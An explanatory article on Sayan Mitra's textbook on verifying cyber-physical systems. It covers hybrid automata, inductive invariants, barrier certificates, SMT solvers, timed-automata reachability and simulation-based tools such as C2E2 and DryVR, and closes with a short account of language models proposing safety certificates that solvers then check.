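# Sayan Mitra's textbook Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems: A Path to Safe Autonomy

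## What is the book, and what problem does it address?

*Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems: A Path to Safe Autonomy* is a graduate textbook by Sayan Mitra, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It covers how to describe mathematically a system in which software controls a physical process, and how to prove that the system meets its requirements. MIT Press published the book, which has eleven chapters and three appendices. Its companion website gives the publication date as 16 February 2021 and the length as 312 pages (Mitra, 2021, *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*). A library record lists it in the Cyber-physical systems series (*Verifying cyber-physical systems*, 2021). A 2013 magazine article by Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray has a similar title, *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems*.

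### Systems, requirements and models

A cyber-physical system is a computer system that monitors or controls a physical process. In *Introduction to the course*, the opening slides of a course that uses the book, Mitra (2021) gives as examples a delivery drone, an electric grid's control system and an insulin pump. A requirement is a statement about *all* the behaviors of such a system. For example, the pump must keep blood glucose within the prescribed range, and a car must stay in its lane under all nominal conditions. A single drive in which the car leaves its lane under those conditions violates the second requirement, however many earlier drives satisfied it.

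An engineer can prove theorems only about a model of a van, which is a mathematical description of the quantities that matter, their possible starting values and the ways they may change. In the 2013 article, Mitra and colleagues describe a vehicle by its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. The position changes at the rates dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ, and the heading changes at the rate dθ/dt = (v/L) tan φ, where φ is the steering angle, which has a physical limit, and L is the distance between the axles. A controller program reads these quantities at regular intervals and sets the steering and the acceleration.

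A model can also allow more than one possible behavior. If a clock may run up to 1% fast or slow, for example, the model allows it to show any value between 99 and 101 after 100 seconds. This is called nondeterminism, and it is the usual way to represent uncertainty about a component or its surroundings.

Verification means proving that every behavior of the model meets the requirement, or finding one that does not. Mitra's slides introduce the idea with a program that must sort a list of numbers. Verifying it yields either a proof that it sorts every possible list correctly or a particular list that it sorts incorrectly. For lane keeping, a failed verification would yield a particular situation, such as a certain road shape combined with a sensor failure, in which the car leaves the lane.

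### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Testing checks a requirement on a finite number of behaviors, but a cyber-physical system usually has uncountably many. For example, a car may start anywhere up to half a metre to either side of the lane's centre. A thousand test drives cover at most a thousand of these positions and leave infinitely many untested, even if the speed, the bend of the road and the sensor delay stay fixed. Engineers fill the gap by assuming that similar starts lead to similar drives. This is often true, but it can fail because software makes decisions at thresholds. A car can brake at one distance from an obstacle and carry on at a slightly greater distance.

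Simulation is cheaper than driving and can usefully expose a crash, but as with driving, even a thousand runs without a crash are weak evidence that no crash is possible. Simulation also has limits of its own. In their article, Mitra and colleagues point out that a simulator records the state only at separate instants. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers two metres between readings a tenth of a second apart. Numerical errors can also carry the computed states away from those the real system would visit, and the total error is hard to bound when the controller changes its commands in sudden steps. They add that Simulink, the engineering package that many designers use, does not support nondeterminism, so each run follows one fixed version of events. They still call such tools indispensable for prototyping and debugging.

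Verification proves properties of a model, so if the model omits something that matters, the real machine can fail in a way the proof never ruled out. In his slides, Mitra lists models as the first challenge of the subject because any proof has to start from assumptions, and he devotes a third of the course to models.

### Alice at the intersection

The 2013 article describes a case with both problems, too few behaviors tested and too little said about assumptions. In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held its Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles in live traffic in a town-like setting. Caltech's entry was Alice, a Ford van with ten cameras, eight laser sensors and 25 processors. A team of 50 students and researchers had spent 15 months programming and testing it, and it had driven itself for more than 300 miles.

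Alice had trouble in a qualifying test, which Wongpiromsarn (2010) describes in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*. Ten to twelve cars with human drivers circled a figure-eight road. Alice had to stop at a T-junction, turn left into the traffic, and keep circling one loop for 30 minutes. In both of its attempts, it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering in the middle of the intersection, and nearly caused a collision.

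The later diagnosis found this loop:

1. The path planner, which draws the route for the next stretch of road, produced a path with a sharp left turn while the van was moving slowly.
2. To protect the steering system, the interface to the hardware limited the rate of steering at low speeds. The van could not turn quickly enough to follow the path.
3. Alice drifted away from the path.
4. A safety subsystem called reactive obstacle avoidance braked hard. Its job was to slow the van whenever it came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path.
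5. The planner computed a new path, which needed an even sharper turn to complete the merge. The braking had meanwhile kept the van at the low speeds where the steering limit applied, so the cycle began again.

Each part of the loop was sensible by itself. The steering limit prevented damage, the braking prevented collisions, and the planner was right to try again. The fault arose only when they combined under very specific conditions, so it went undetected during the 300 miles. *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, reports that it also went undetected in thousands of hours of simulation. The team had tested each component separately, against assumptions about the other components that Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal". Nobody had given the planner's designers a testable statement of which turns the controller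 could not make.

The article recommends what it calls open modeling. The designer of a component has to state precisely everything that the component's surroundings may do, then design and test the component against all of it. In the article's model of Alice's controller, a brake command and a new path are both inputs that can arrive at any moment, and the model must define what the controller does in each case. The drawback is that the more the surroundings are allowed to do, the more behaviors the analysis must cover.

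Applying the approach to a corrected model of Alice produced a proof that the van stays within a fixed distance of its planned path if the brakes do not come on too often, the turns are not too sharp for the length of the path, and the controller does not run too slowly for the van's top speed. The analysis defines these limits exactly in terms of the vehicle's and the controller's parameters. The proof therefore also gives the people who write the planner and the braking system a specification, which the Caltech team had lacked.

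The researchers built their model after the failure, when they already knew which parts had interacted. The case is good evidence that the mathematics can express such a defect and rule it out, but weaker evidence that a team working in 2006 would have thought to put the steering limit into the planner's model. A rule that forces designers to write such things down must make that more likely, though.

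### From course notes to a textbook

The book began as Mitra's course notes, and Mitra finished writing it in 2019-2020. In a university news story, *Mitra publishes new textbook on verification techniques* (Roehrs, 2021), Mitra called the decision to write it a "miscalculation" of the work involved in turning notes into a book, and said the hardest part was deciding what to exclude.

The book's main aim was to join two kinds of mathematics that universities usually teach separately. Computer science students learn automata and logic, which describe programs as sequences of separate steps, while electrical engineers learn differential equations, which describe quantities that change continuously. Mitra says each group is uneasy with the other's tools, and the book offers one viewpoint for both. The defect in Alice cannot be found with either kind of mathematics alone, because the planner's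 decisions are steps in a program and the van's motion is a solution of differential equations. The book covers reachable states and invariants for programs in chapter 2, for differential equations in chapter 3 and for the combination of the two in chapter 4.

### The chapters

After an introduction, chapters 2 to 5 deal with models. Chapter 2 covers computation, chapter 3 covers physics, and chapter 4 covers hybrid automata, which change both continuously and in sudden steps.

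Chapter 5 covers how to build a large model from smaller ones. Mitra's slides for the chapter, *Composition*, give rules for connecting components. If a controller can send a "brake on" signal, the vehicle model must define a response to it in every state, and no two components may control the same output. According to the slides, valid components can still form an invalid model. For example, if a plant's output equals its input and the controller adds one to whatever it receives, connecting the two in a loop requires a number to equal itself plus one.

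Chapter 6 covers requirements, including two safety standards, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. DO-178C sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm. Slides by Mitra list 71 objectives for software whose failure would be catastrophic and none for software whose failure would have no effect. The slides also give the standard's coverage rules, one of which requires every statement of the source code to be run by at least one test. Tests can satisfy that rule without ever producing the sequence of events that trapped Alice. The chapter also covers temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Mitra's *CTL Model Checking* gives the example of a light that must eventually turn red, with an orange light blinking before that. A list of forbidden states cannot express this requirement because it concerns a sequence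 of events.

Chapter 7 covers invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the system can reach, and ways to prove them.

Chapter 8 is about abstraction, which means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that allows at least the same behaviors. If the simpler model can never do anything unsafe, neither can the original. In his slides *Abstractions*, Mitra replaces a bouncing ball with a countdown timer. A ball thrown upward at speed v₀ under gravity g lands after 2v₀/g seconds, so at 9.8 metres per second on Earth the timer starts at two seconds. If each bounce halves the speed, the next countdown is one second. The timer leaves out the ball's height and speed but keeps the time of every bounce, which is enough to check any requirement about timing alone. A simpler model may also allow behaviors that the original does not, and these can produce false alarms. The slides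 therefore include a procedure that checks each apparent failure against the original model and, if the failure is not real, adds some detail to the simpler model and tries again.

Chapter 9 covers reachability analysis, the computation of all the states that a system can get to.

Chapter 10 goes beyond safety to progress requirements, under which a system must eventually reach a goal. A car that never leaves the garage won't hit anyone, but it won't reach its destination either. One way to prove progress is to find a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever. In an example from Mitra's *Progress verification*, a program has two counters, x and y. Each step either lowers x by one and raises y by one, or lowers y by one. Both kinds of step lower 2x + y by one, so a run that starts at x = 3 and y = 2 must end within eight steps.

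The continuous counterpart of this argument concerns stability, which is roughly the tendency of a system to settle at a resting state. According to the lecture notes *progress analysis*, a system that switches between two modes can be unstable even when each mode is stable by itself. One remedy is to switch slowly. Each switch may raise a measure of the system's energy, but the system still settles if this measure falls more between switches than it rises at each switch.

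Chapter 11, on data-driven verification, returns to simulation. It combines a finite number of runs with bounds on how far apart neighboring runs can drift, to cover infinitely many behaviors. The three appendices provide background in linear algebra and real analysis, background in computability and complexity, and a reference for the book's modeling language.

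## How does the book describe a system and prove that it stays safe?

The basic model in the book is the automaton, which has four parts: variables, start states, actions and transitions. A state gives a value to every variable, and the system may begin in any of the start states. Actions are names for the things that can happen. A transition consists of a state, an action and a next state, and means that the action can take the system from the first state to the second. In the modeling language in Mitra's slides *Modeling Computation*, each action has a precondition, which determines when the action can occur, and an effect, which sets the variables' new values.

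### One token in a ring

Chapter 2 includes an example by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Several processes share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. They form a ring, and each can read only its own number and the number stored by the process before it. A process may use the printer while it holds a token. It finds out whether it has the token by comparing the two numbers, so no object travels round the ring. *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (Dijkstra, 1974) gave the rule but left out the proof.

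With three processes, numbered 0 to 2, and four possible values, 0 to 3, the rule is as follows:

- Process 0 holds a token if its number equals that of process 2. Its move is to add one to its number, with 3 going back to 0.
- Process 1 or 2 holds a token if its number differs from that of the process before it. Its move is to copy that process's number.

Only a process with a token can move. From (0,0,0), the ring runs like this:

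| State | Token holder | Move |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | process 0 | adds one |
| (1,0,0) | process 1 | copies the 1 |
| (1,1,0) | process 2 | copies the 1 |
| (1,1,1) | process 0 | adds one |
| (2,1,1) | process 1 | copies the 2 |

A run like this, which begins in a start state and follows the transitions, is called an execution. After twelve moves the ring returns to (0,0,0), so the executions from that state visit only 12 of the 64 possible states. Those 12 form the reachable set, which Mitra (2025) describes as "Everything that can happen" in *Discrete models, reachability, and Invariance*.

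An invariant is any set of states that contains every reachable state, so it describes a property that always holds. "Exactly one process holds a token" is an invariant of the ring. It is true of 28 states, including some that can't be reached from (0,0,0), such as (3,1,1). It is still an invariant because it holds in every state the ring can reach.

To prove the invariant, first check the start state. In (0,0,0) only process 0 holds a token. Then suppose that exactly one process holds a token, and consider each possible move:

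1. If process 0 moves, it was the only holder, so processes 1 and 2 both matched the process before them. The state was therefore (a,a,a), and it becomes (a+1,a,a), with 3 + 1 counting as 0. Only process 1 now holds a token.
2. If process 1 moves, the state was (a,b,b) with a and b different. It becomes (a,a,b), and only process 2 holds a token.
3. If process 2 moves, the state was (a,a,b) with a and b different. It becomes (a,a,a), and only process 0 holds a token.

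Mitra works through the first case for a ring of any length and leaves the others as an exercise. The general argument is hardly longer than this one. Listing the states soon becomes infeasible, since a ring of 20 processes with 21 values has more than 10²⁶ of them. The proof assumes that a process reads its neighbor's number and changes its own in a single indivisible step. A network with delayed messages would need a different model and a new proof.

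Starting from (0,0,0), only one process can move at each step. A fault can put the ring in a state such as (0,1,2), where processes 1 and 2 both hold tokens and the automaton allows either to move. Mitra calls this choice between actions external nondeterminism, and distinguishes it from internal nondeterminism, where a single action has several possible results, like the toss of a coin. Dijkstra designed the ring to return to a single token from any state, whichever process moves, and with three processes and four values it needs at most two moves.

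### Adding motion

A car's position changes continuously, so a model of a car needs a fifth part, a set of trajectories. A trajectory gives the values of the variables at every moment in a time interval, usually as the solution of a differential equation. An automaton with trajectories is called a hybrid automaton. Its executions alternate between trajectories, which change the variables continuously, and actions, which change them suddenly. After an action, the next trajectory starts from the new values.

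Mitra's slides *Modeling Cyberphysical Systems* model a thermostat with two control states, "on" and "off", and the temperature follows a different differential equation in each. Suppose the precondition for switching off is a temperature of at least 22 degrees, and the model allows the heater to stay on only up to 23 degrees. The heater may then switch off at any temperature between the two, and the model has a different execution for each. The 23-degree limit is a *mode invariant*, a condition that a trajectory must satisfy for as long as it lasts. Unlike an ordinary invariant, which must be proved, a mode invariant is an assumption written into the model.

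The slides call the bouncing ball the "Hello world" of cyber-physical systems, after the traditional first program for beginners. Its variables are the height x and the upward velocity v. The ball starts at rest at height h. While it is in the air, dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −g, where g is gravity, and the mode invariant is x ≥ 0. The only action is a bounce. Its precondition is x = 0 and v < 0, and its effect is to replace v with −cv, where c is the rebound factor.

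### Infinitely many bounces

If the ball is dropped from 10 metres, with gravity of 10 metres per second squared and a rebound factor of 0.5, it first lands after √2, or about 1.41, seconds at 14.1 metres per second. It leaves the ground at half that speed, rises to 2.5 metres and lands again 1.41 seconds after the first bounce. Each later flight takes half as long as the one before, so the ball bounces infinitely many times in 1.41 + 1.41 + 0.71 + 0.35 + …, or about 4.24, seconds.

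An execution with infinitely many transitions in a finite time is called Zeno. Here it means that the model has no states after 4.24 seconds. If an engineer adds a clock to the model, "the clock never reaches 4.25 seconds" becomes a true invariant, but a correct proof of it would be useless for reasoning about real balls. More seriously, a requirement that a system could violate only after five seconds would hold in such a model only because the model's time ends before then.

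Mitra concludes that mixing discrete transitions with continuous motion "can be tricky". The problem comes from two simplifications, that a bounce takes no time and that the ball keeps the same fraction of its speed however slowly it lands. One fix is to add a control state for a ball at rest, which the ball enters when it lands at less than, say, 0.1 metres per second. With the numbers above, this happens at the ninth landing, and time can then continue without limit.

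### Inductive invariants

The argument for the token ring works for hybrid automata too. Chapter 7 has a theorem, which appears in Mitra's slides *Cyberphysical Systems*, that a set of states is an invariant if it meets two conditions:

- It contains every start state.
- No transition or trajectory that begins inside the set leads out of it.

A set of states is an inductive invariant if every execution begins inside it and no step can leave it. By induction on the length of an execution, every execution then stays inside the set. An engineer can therefore prove something about executions of any length by examining one step at a time.

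For the ball, "the height is at least 0" is easy to prove. The ball starts above the ground, a bounce does not change its height, and the mode invariant rules out any trajectory that goes below the ground. Mitra then asks which parts of the model this proof used. It did not use gravity or the rebound factor, so it would work equally well for a ball that gained speed at every bounce. The proof only recovers what the modeler had already assumed in the mode invariant, that the ball never goes below the ground.

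The condition "the height is at most 10" is true because the ball starts at 10 metres and loses energy at each bounce, but it is not inductive. A ball at height 10 with an upward speed of 5 satisfies this condition, but then rises to 11.25 metres and violates it.

No execution of the model reaches that state, but the induction still fails because the second condition applies to every state in the set, reachable or not. A failed proof may therefore mean that the system is unsafe, or only that the proposed set includes states the system cannot reach.

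The remedy is to find a smaller set that leaves out the troublesome states and still implies the requirement. The slides add a counter k for the number of bounces and propose the equation v² = 2g(hc²ᵏ − x), which gives the ball's exact speed at each height after k bounces. A simpler inequality, used here as a worked illustration and not taken from the book, is enough for the height limit:

v²/2 + 10x ≤ 100

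The left-hand side is the ball's energy per kilogram. The inequality meets both conditions:

- **Start.** At height 10 and speed 0 the energy is exactly 100.
- **Bounce.** The height is 0 and the speed halves, so the energy falls to a quarter of its previous value.
- **Flight.** The energy changes at the rate v·dv/dt + 10·dx/dt = −10v + 10v = 0, so it stays the same.

Since v²/2 cannot be negative, 10x is at most 100 and the height is at most 10. The state with height 10 and speed 5 has an energy of 112.5, so it is no longer in the set.

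The inequality is weaker than the equation in the slides, but it covers more cases. The proof requires only that a bounce does not increase the ball's speed, so it still holds if the rebound factor varies unpredictably between 0 and 1 from one bounce to the next, which would make the equation false. The proof applies only to this model, however. A ball that starts with an upward push, or lands on a floor that is moving upward, can go above 10 metres without contradicting the proof.

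Checking transitions and trajectories separately also helps with larger systems. *Safety verification of model helicopter controller using hybrid input/output automata* applies the method to a supervisor for the pitch of a model helicopter with inaccurate sensors and limited actuators. According to its abstract, splitting the induction into independent discrete and continuous parts made the proof manageable.

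### Avoiding the differential equation

The flight check above did not use a formula for the ball's path. That path has a simple formula, x = 10 − 5t² for the first fall, but many differential equations have no formula for their solutions. Chapter 7 therefore covers ways to prove invariants without solving the equation.

One way to prove that trajectories stay in a set uses subtangential conditions. A trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to check the direction of motion there. If the boundary and the equation are reasonably smooth, and the motion at every boundary point is inward or along the boundary, the trajectory stays in the set. On a graph of the ball's height x against its velocity v, the states with an energy of exactly 100 form a curve that is one edge of the set, and the ball's state moves along it. The other edge is the ground, where the mode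 invariant ends the trajectory and the ball bounces. The condition fails for "height at most 10" because the motion crosses the boundary x = 10 outward wherever v is positive.

Another way to prove safety is to use a barrier certificate, a function that separates the unsafe states from every state the system can reach. Prajna and Jadbabaie extended the idea to hybrid systems in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. The function, B, must be zero or negative in every start state and positive in every unsafe state, and no trajectory or transition may take it from zero or below to a positive value. If heights above 10 are unsafe, B = v²/2 + 10x − 100 is a barrier certificate for the ball.

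The trajectory condition in the first theorem of the paper by Prajna and Jadbabaie is slightly too weak, because it requires only that B not be rising at states where B is zero. For example, suppose a point moves right along a line at speed 1, from −1 towards an unsafe region that begins at 1, and B = x³. The rate of change of B is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the condition holds, but the point still enters the unsafe region. Their second version avoids the problem by requiring that B never rise, which is true of the ball's energy. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 test problems for methods that find barrier certificates, instead requires B to be strictly falling wherever it is zero.

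### What a solver checks

Software can do much of this checking. A satisfiability solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and searches for values that make it true. A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver also handles statements about numbers and other kinds of data. Bjørner (2025), in *SMT Solving Fundamentals*, gives the example of x ≥ 0, y = x + 1, and either y > 2 or y < 1. The logical part of the solver might first try y < 1. The arithmetic part finds that this conflicts with the first two statements, so the solver rules out that combination and tries y > 2, which allows the solution x = 2 and y = 3.

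To check an invariant, the engineer asks the solver for a violation. Mitra's tutorial *Modern SMT Solvers and Verification* writes the two conditions of an inductive invariant for a discrete automaton as a single formula, and a state that makes the formula false is a violation. For the ball, the search comes down to three questions:

| Question | Height ≤ 10 | v²/2 + 10x ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Is any start state outside the set? | no | no |
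| Can a bounce lead out of the set? | no | no |
| Can the left-hand side be rising when it is at its limit? | yes, for example at x = 10, v = 5 | no |

If the solver reports that no violation exists, the condition holds for all of the infinitely many states. If it returns a violation, the proposed invariant fails, although the system may still be safe. The solver can also run out of time. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes another inconclusive result, in which the solver finds only that a slightly loosened version of the question has a solution.

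SMT solvers work much better on some kinds of mathematics than on others. Cao and colleagues tested them on 81 certificates of safety or stability already known to be correct. The solvers confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in under two seconds each on average, but only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems, even with 15 minutes for each condition. The vehicle model in the previous section is in the harder group because it contains sines and cosines.

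### Finding the invariant

None of this produces the invariant. The survey *ESBMC* (2026), about a tool that verifies C programs, describes writing such strengthened properties by hand as a primary barrier to using inductive verification in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) notes that no algorithm can find an adequate invariant for every program and requirement.

One partial solution is to choose the form of the certificate and have a computer find the coefficients. For the ball, suppose B = av² + bx + d. In flight, B changes at the rate (b − 20a)v. Since v can be positive or negative, b must equal 20a to keep B from ever rising. Choosing a = 1/2 gives b = 10, and the start and unsafe states then require d = −100. This is the same energy certificate as before, but finding it this way takes no knowledge of physics. Without the v² term there would be no solution, so someone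 still has to guess a suitable form. Prajna and Jadbabaie automate the search for coefficients when the system and the certificate are both polynomials. Their method tries to write the required expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative.

Language models are now good at this guessing. Taheri and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of 100 *BarrierBench* problems with a single prompt, and 90 when their software also gave it similar solved examples and reported each failed check. However, their checker sometimes replaced difficult functions with polynomial approximations, and a proof about an approximation does not automatically apply to the original system.

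Cao and colleagues did not accept such substitutions. When the SMT solvers could not settle a condition, a language model tried to write a proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. This combination verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 57 when only SMT solvers did the checking. Wrong certificates from the language model do not make the result less trustworthy, because a system counts as verified only after a solver or Lean has confirmed its certificate. The other 24 systems remain unresolved, and some or all of them may be safe.

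## How can a computer work out everything a system might do?

A person or program has to guess an invariant before using it to prove safety, but reachability analysis, the subject of chapter 9, needs no guess. A computer calculates the reachable set, or a larger set that contains it, and checks whether any unsafe state lies inside. It can always do this exactly for some classes of model, but it usually has to approximate for models of real vehicles. The data-driven methods in chapter 11 use simulations to help with the approximation.

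### Searching a graph

If an automaton has finitely many states, a computer can find all the reachable ones by searching a graph in which each state is a point and each transition is an arrow. In the token ring, the search starts at (0,0,0), follows every arrow, and stops when no arrow leads to a new state. If it has found no unsafe state by then, the ring is safe. Mitra notes in the slides *Reachability analysis* that the running time is at most proportional to the number of states plus the number of transitions.

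A clock can take infinitely many values, so this search no longer works once the model includes one. In 1994 Rajeev Alur and David Dill solved this problem for timed automata, which have finitely many control states and some clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition may compare a clock with a whole number and may reset it to zero.

Mitra's example is a light switch. Someone can press it whenever at least 2 time units have passed since the last press, and the light goes off by itself 15 time units after it came on. The model needs two clocks, x for the time since the last press and y for the time since the light came on. Most differences between clock values have no effect on which control states the switch can reach. Two states with the same control state are equivalent if they agree on three things:

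- the whole-number part of each clock, unless the clock has passed the largest constant the model compares it with
- which clocks show exactly a whole number
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts

For example, the clock values x = 0.3 and y = 4.7 are equivalent to x = 0.1 and y = 4.2, because in both cases y reaches 5 before x reaches 1. With x = 0.7 and y = 4.3, x reaches 1 first, and a different transition might become possible. Alur and Dill call each group of equivalent clock values a region. There are finitely many regions, so a computer can build a finite automaton out of them and search it as before. This region automaton loses the exact times of events but visits the same control states as the original.

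Mitra's slides give an upper bound on the number of regions, counted separately for each control state. For n clocks it is the number of control states, times n!, times 2ⁿ, times a factor of 2c + 2 for each clock, where c is the largest constant for that clock. The switch has two control states and largest constants of 2 and 15, so the bound is 2 × 2 × 4 × 6 × 32 = 3,072. (A direct count gives 504.)

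Fractional constants are allowed too, but they raise the bound. If the constants are 2.25 and 15.5, multiplying everything by 4 turns them into the integers 9 and 62, and the bound becomes 40,320, even though the switch behaves almost identically. Extra clocks raise the bound even more, to over 10²⁴ with ten clocks and a largest constant of 15 for each.

The method is still useful for models with few clocks. The slides describe a 2010 study in which researchers used a tool called UPPAAL to check a protocol for coordinating web transactions. Their model of the protocol was more than 600 lines of code. The protocol could enter an invalid state under every model of the communication channel except one that delivers messages in the order they were sent.

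### Where exact answers end

Few physical quantities change at a constant rate, as clocks do. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; first published in 1995) describes a water tank whose level rises at 1 to 3 centimetres per second or falls at 2 to 4, depending on a valve. The model of the tank is a rectangular hybrid automaton, in which each variable's rate may vary within a fixed interval and transitions compare variables only with constants.

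The paper proves that a computer can always decide which control states are reachable if the automaton is also *initialized*. This means that a variable gets a new value from a fixed interval whenever its range of rates changes. The proof replaces each variable with two, one for its lowest possible value and one for its highest, and then rescales these so that they behave like clocks.

Initialization is a restrictive condition. It forbids the water level from keeping its value when its rate of change switches, which is what happens if the valve may turn at any level between 5 and 10 centimetres. A valve that turns at exactly 10 centimetres is acceptable, because the model can assign the level the value 10 again.

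Without initialization the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every rectangular hybrid automaton. The proof shows that such an automaton can imitate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two whole-number counters. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is not zero. In a second set of slides, also called *Reachability analysis*, Mitra gives a program that multiplies 2 by 3. It sets one counter to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to the other counter and subtracts 1 from the first until the first is zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter program, whether it eventually halts.

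The automaton stores each counter as the size of a continuous variable. In one version, a clock c has the value 2 when the counter is 0, 1 when it is 1, 1/2 when it is 2, and so on. Adding one to the counter therefore means halving c. The automaton does this with a variable z that can rise at speed 1 or speed 2, in two rounds of 4 time units each. Suppose c starts at 1:

1. After 3 time units, c reaches 4. The automaton resets c and z to 0, and z starts rising at speed 1. The round ends one time unit later with z = 1, so z now holds a copy of c's original value.
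2. In the second round, z starts from 1 and rises at speed 2. It reaches 8 after 3.5 time units, and the automaton then resets c to 0. The round ends half a time unit later with c = 0.5.

The second step breaks the initialization condition because z changes speed but keeps its value. Using the two speeds in the opposite order doubles c, which subtracts one from the counter, and checking whether c = 2 tests for zero. With these operations, the automaton can run any two-counter program, and it reaches a particular control state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that always decided reachability would therefore also decide halting, which is impossible.

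This construction needs infinite precision. It stores the number 100 as 2⁻⁹⁹, and no physical system could reliably distinguish that value from 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem rules out an exact algorithm for the whole class, but not approximate methods or exact answers about particular models.

### Settling for a larger set

Because the problem is undecidable, Mitra's slides relax it in two ways. First, the computer considers only what the system can do within a time limit, such as the next 50 seconds, so a proof of safety doesn't cover anything later. (The energy invariant for the bouncing ball had no such limit.) Second, the computer calculates an over-approximation, which is a set that contains all the reachable states and possibly others. If this set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe up to the time limit, but an unsafe state in it may be a false alarm, as with the simplified models of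 chapter 8.

The computer builds the set in short time steps and has to store the result of each step as a shape. Rectangles, or boxes in higher dimensions, are the simplest, since they need only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. But they can grow very quickly. Suppose the system's motion rotates every state in a plane around the origin, and the starting set is a square centred there. After an eighth of a turn the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square that contains it has twice the area. If the computer stores a new enclosing square after every eighth of a turn, the stored set has 256 times the original area after one full turn, even though every state is back where it started.

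Other shapes avoid this problem. A polytope has flat faces at any angle, so it can follow the turning square exactly, but storing it can take a lot of memory. Even a plain box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners. An ellipsoid remains an ellipsoid when it turns or stretches, but the computer must add ellipsoids to allow for a disturbance, and the sum is generally some other shape. A zonotope is built by adding line segments around a centre. It remains a zonotope when it turns, and the computer can add two zonotopes by joining their lists of segments, although the lists get longer as the calculation goes on.

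Tools that use different shapes can produce sets of very different sizes. In *Verse*, Li, Braught and colleagues (2026) compared their box-based tool, also called Verse, with CORA, which uses zonotopes, and JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes and a more flexible representation called Taylor models. They measured a set's size by the total length of the sides of the smallest box around it. On a gearbox model, Verse's final set was 1,915 times the size of the starting set, compared with 17.6 times for CORA and 2.18 times for JuliaReach. The gearbox is especially hard for boxes because its parts collide often, and Verse draws a new box at each collision. On a seven-variable model without sudden transitions, Verse produced the tightest set of the three and took 0.86 seconds, compared with 154 for CORA. The tools differ in more than their shapes, so neither result isolates the effect of shape.

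### From simulations to proofs

Section by section, an engineer could also cover the starting set with simulations, if each one could stand for all the trajectories that start nearby. A discrepancy function makes this possible. It gives an upper bound on how far apart two trajectories can be at a given time, and the bound shrinks to zero as their starting points come together. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, set out the method:

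1. Cover the starting set with small pieces and run a simulation from the centre of each.
2. Widen each simulation by the discrepancy function. The resulting tube contains every trajectory that starts in that piece.
3. If the tube avoids all unsafe states, discard the piece as safe. If some stretch of the tube lies entirely among unsafe states, report the system as unsafe, with the simulation as evidence.
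4. Otherwise, split the piece into smaller ones and repeat. If no pieces remain, the system is safe up to the time limit.

The number of simulations depends on how fast trajectories separate. Suppose distances grow as eᵗ for 2 time units, and the widening may not exceed 0.1. Since e² is about 7.39, each simulation covers starting points within 0.1/7.39, or about 0.0135, of its own. A starting interval of length 1 then needs 37 simulations, and a three-dimensional cube cut the same way needs 37³, or 50,653. Running for 3 time units instead of 2 raises these counts to 101 and over a million. The actual method can need fewer simulations, because it splits only the pieces whose tubes come close to unsafe states.

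A poor discrepancy function also wastes simulations. The University of Illinois at Urbana Champaign's slides *Data-driven verification* give the example dx/dt = −2x, where all trajectories approach zero and so get closer together. A simple bound uses only the fact that the rate changes by at most 2 for each unit of x, so it allows distances to grow as e²ᵗ. With the same limits as before, it requires 273 simulations. A better bound accounts for the direction of the change and shows that distances shrink as e⁻²ᵗ, so five simulations are enough.

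### Using the equations: C2E2

C2E2, a tool from Mitra's group, calculates discrepancy functions from the model's differential equations. It also handles the simulator's limits described in the 2013 article. Each simulation produces a series of small sets that together contain the true trajectory at every moment, including between readings. A widened tube may overlap the states where a sudden transition can occur even when no real trajectory reaches them, so the tool labels each part of a tube according to whether the system can definitely reach it or only might.

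The method's answers of "safe" and "unsafe" are always correct for the model. It can run forever on some systems, but it always finishes if the system is robustly safe or robustly unsafe, which means roughly that small enough changes to the starting set and the transition conditions would not alter the answer.

According to the slides, C2E2 was the first tool to verify certain requirements of a well-known engine-control benchmark, such as keeping the air-fuel ratio within a given range. The proof applies to a simplified version of the original Simulink model, because the researchers first had to replace lookup tables with polynomials and delays with simpler filters, and make the controller run continuously.

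### Learning from a black box: DryVR

DryVR does not need equations for a system's motion. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) observed in *DRYVR* that the software that decides when a car brakes or changes lanes is often fairly clean code, while the car's motion depends on hundreds of parameters and is available only through a simulator. Their tool takes a graph of the control states, with a time window for each switch between them, and treats the simulator as a black box.

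DryVR assumes that the distance between trajectories grows by at most a factor of Keᵞᵗ, and estimates K and γ from simulations. The logarithm of this bound is a straight line in t, so the program plots the logarithm of the growth in distance against time for every pair of simulations and finds a line that lies above all the points.

The line might still be too low for a pair that DryVR did not simulate, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. According to the paper, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) random samples are enough to ensure, with probability 1 − δ, that the line fails for less than a fraction ε of cases. By this formula, 461 samples give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. However, the paper's short proof assumes the line was fixed before the sampling. Since the samples determine the line, a rigorous guarantee needs somewhat more of them.

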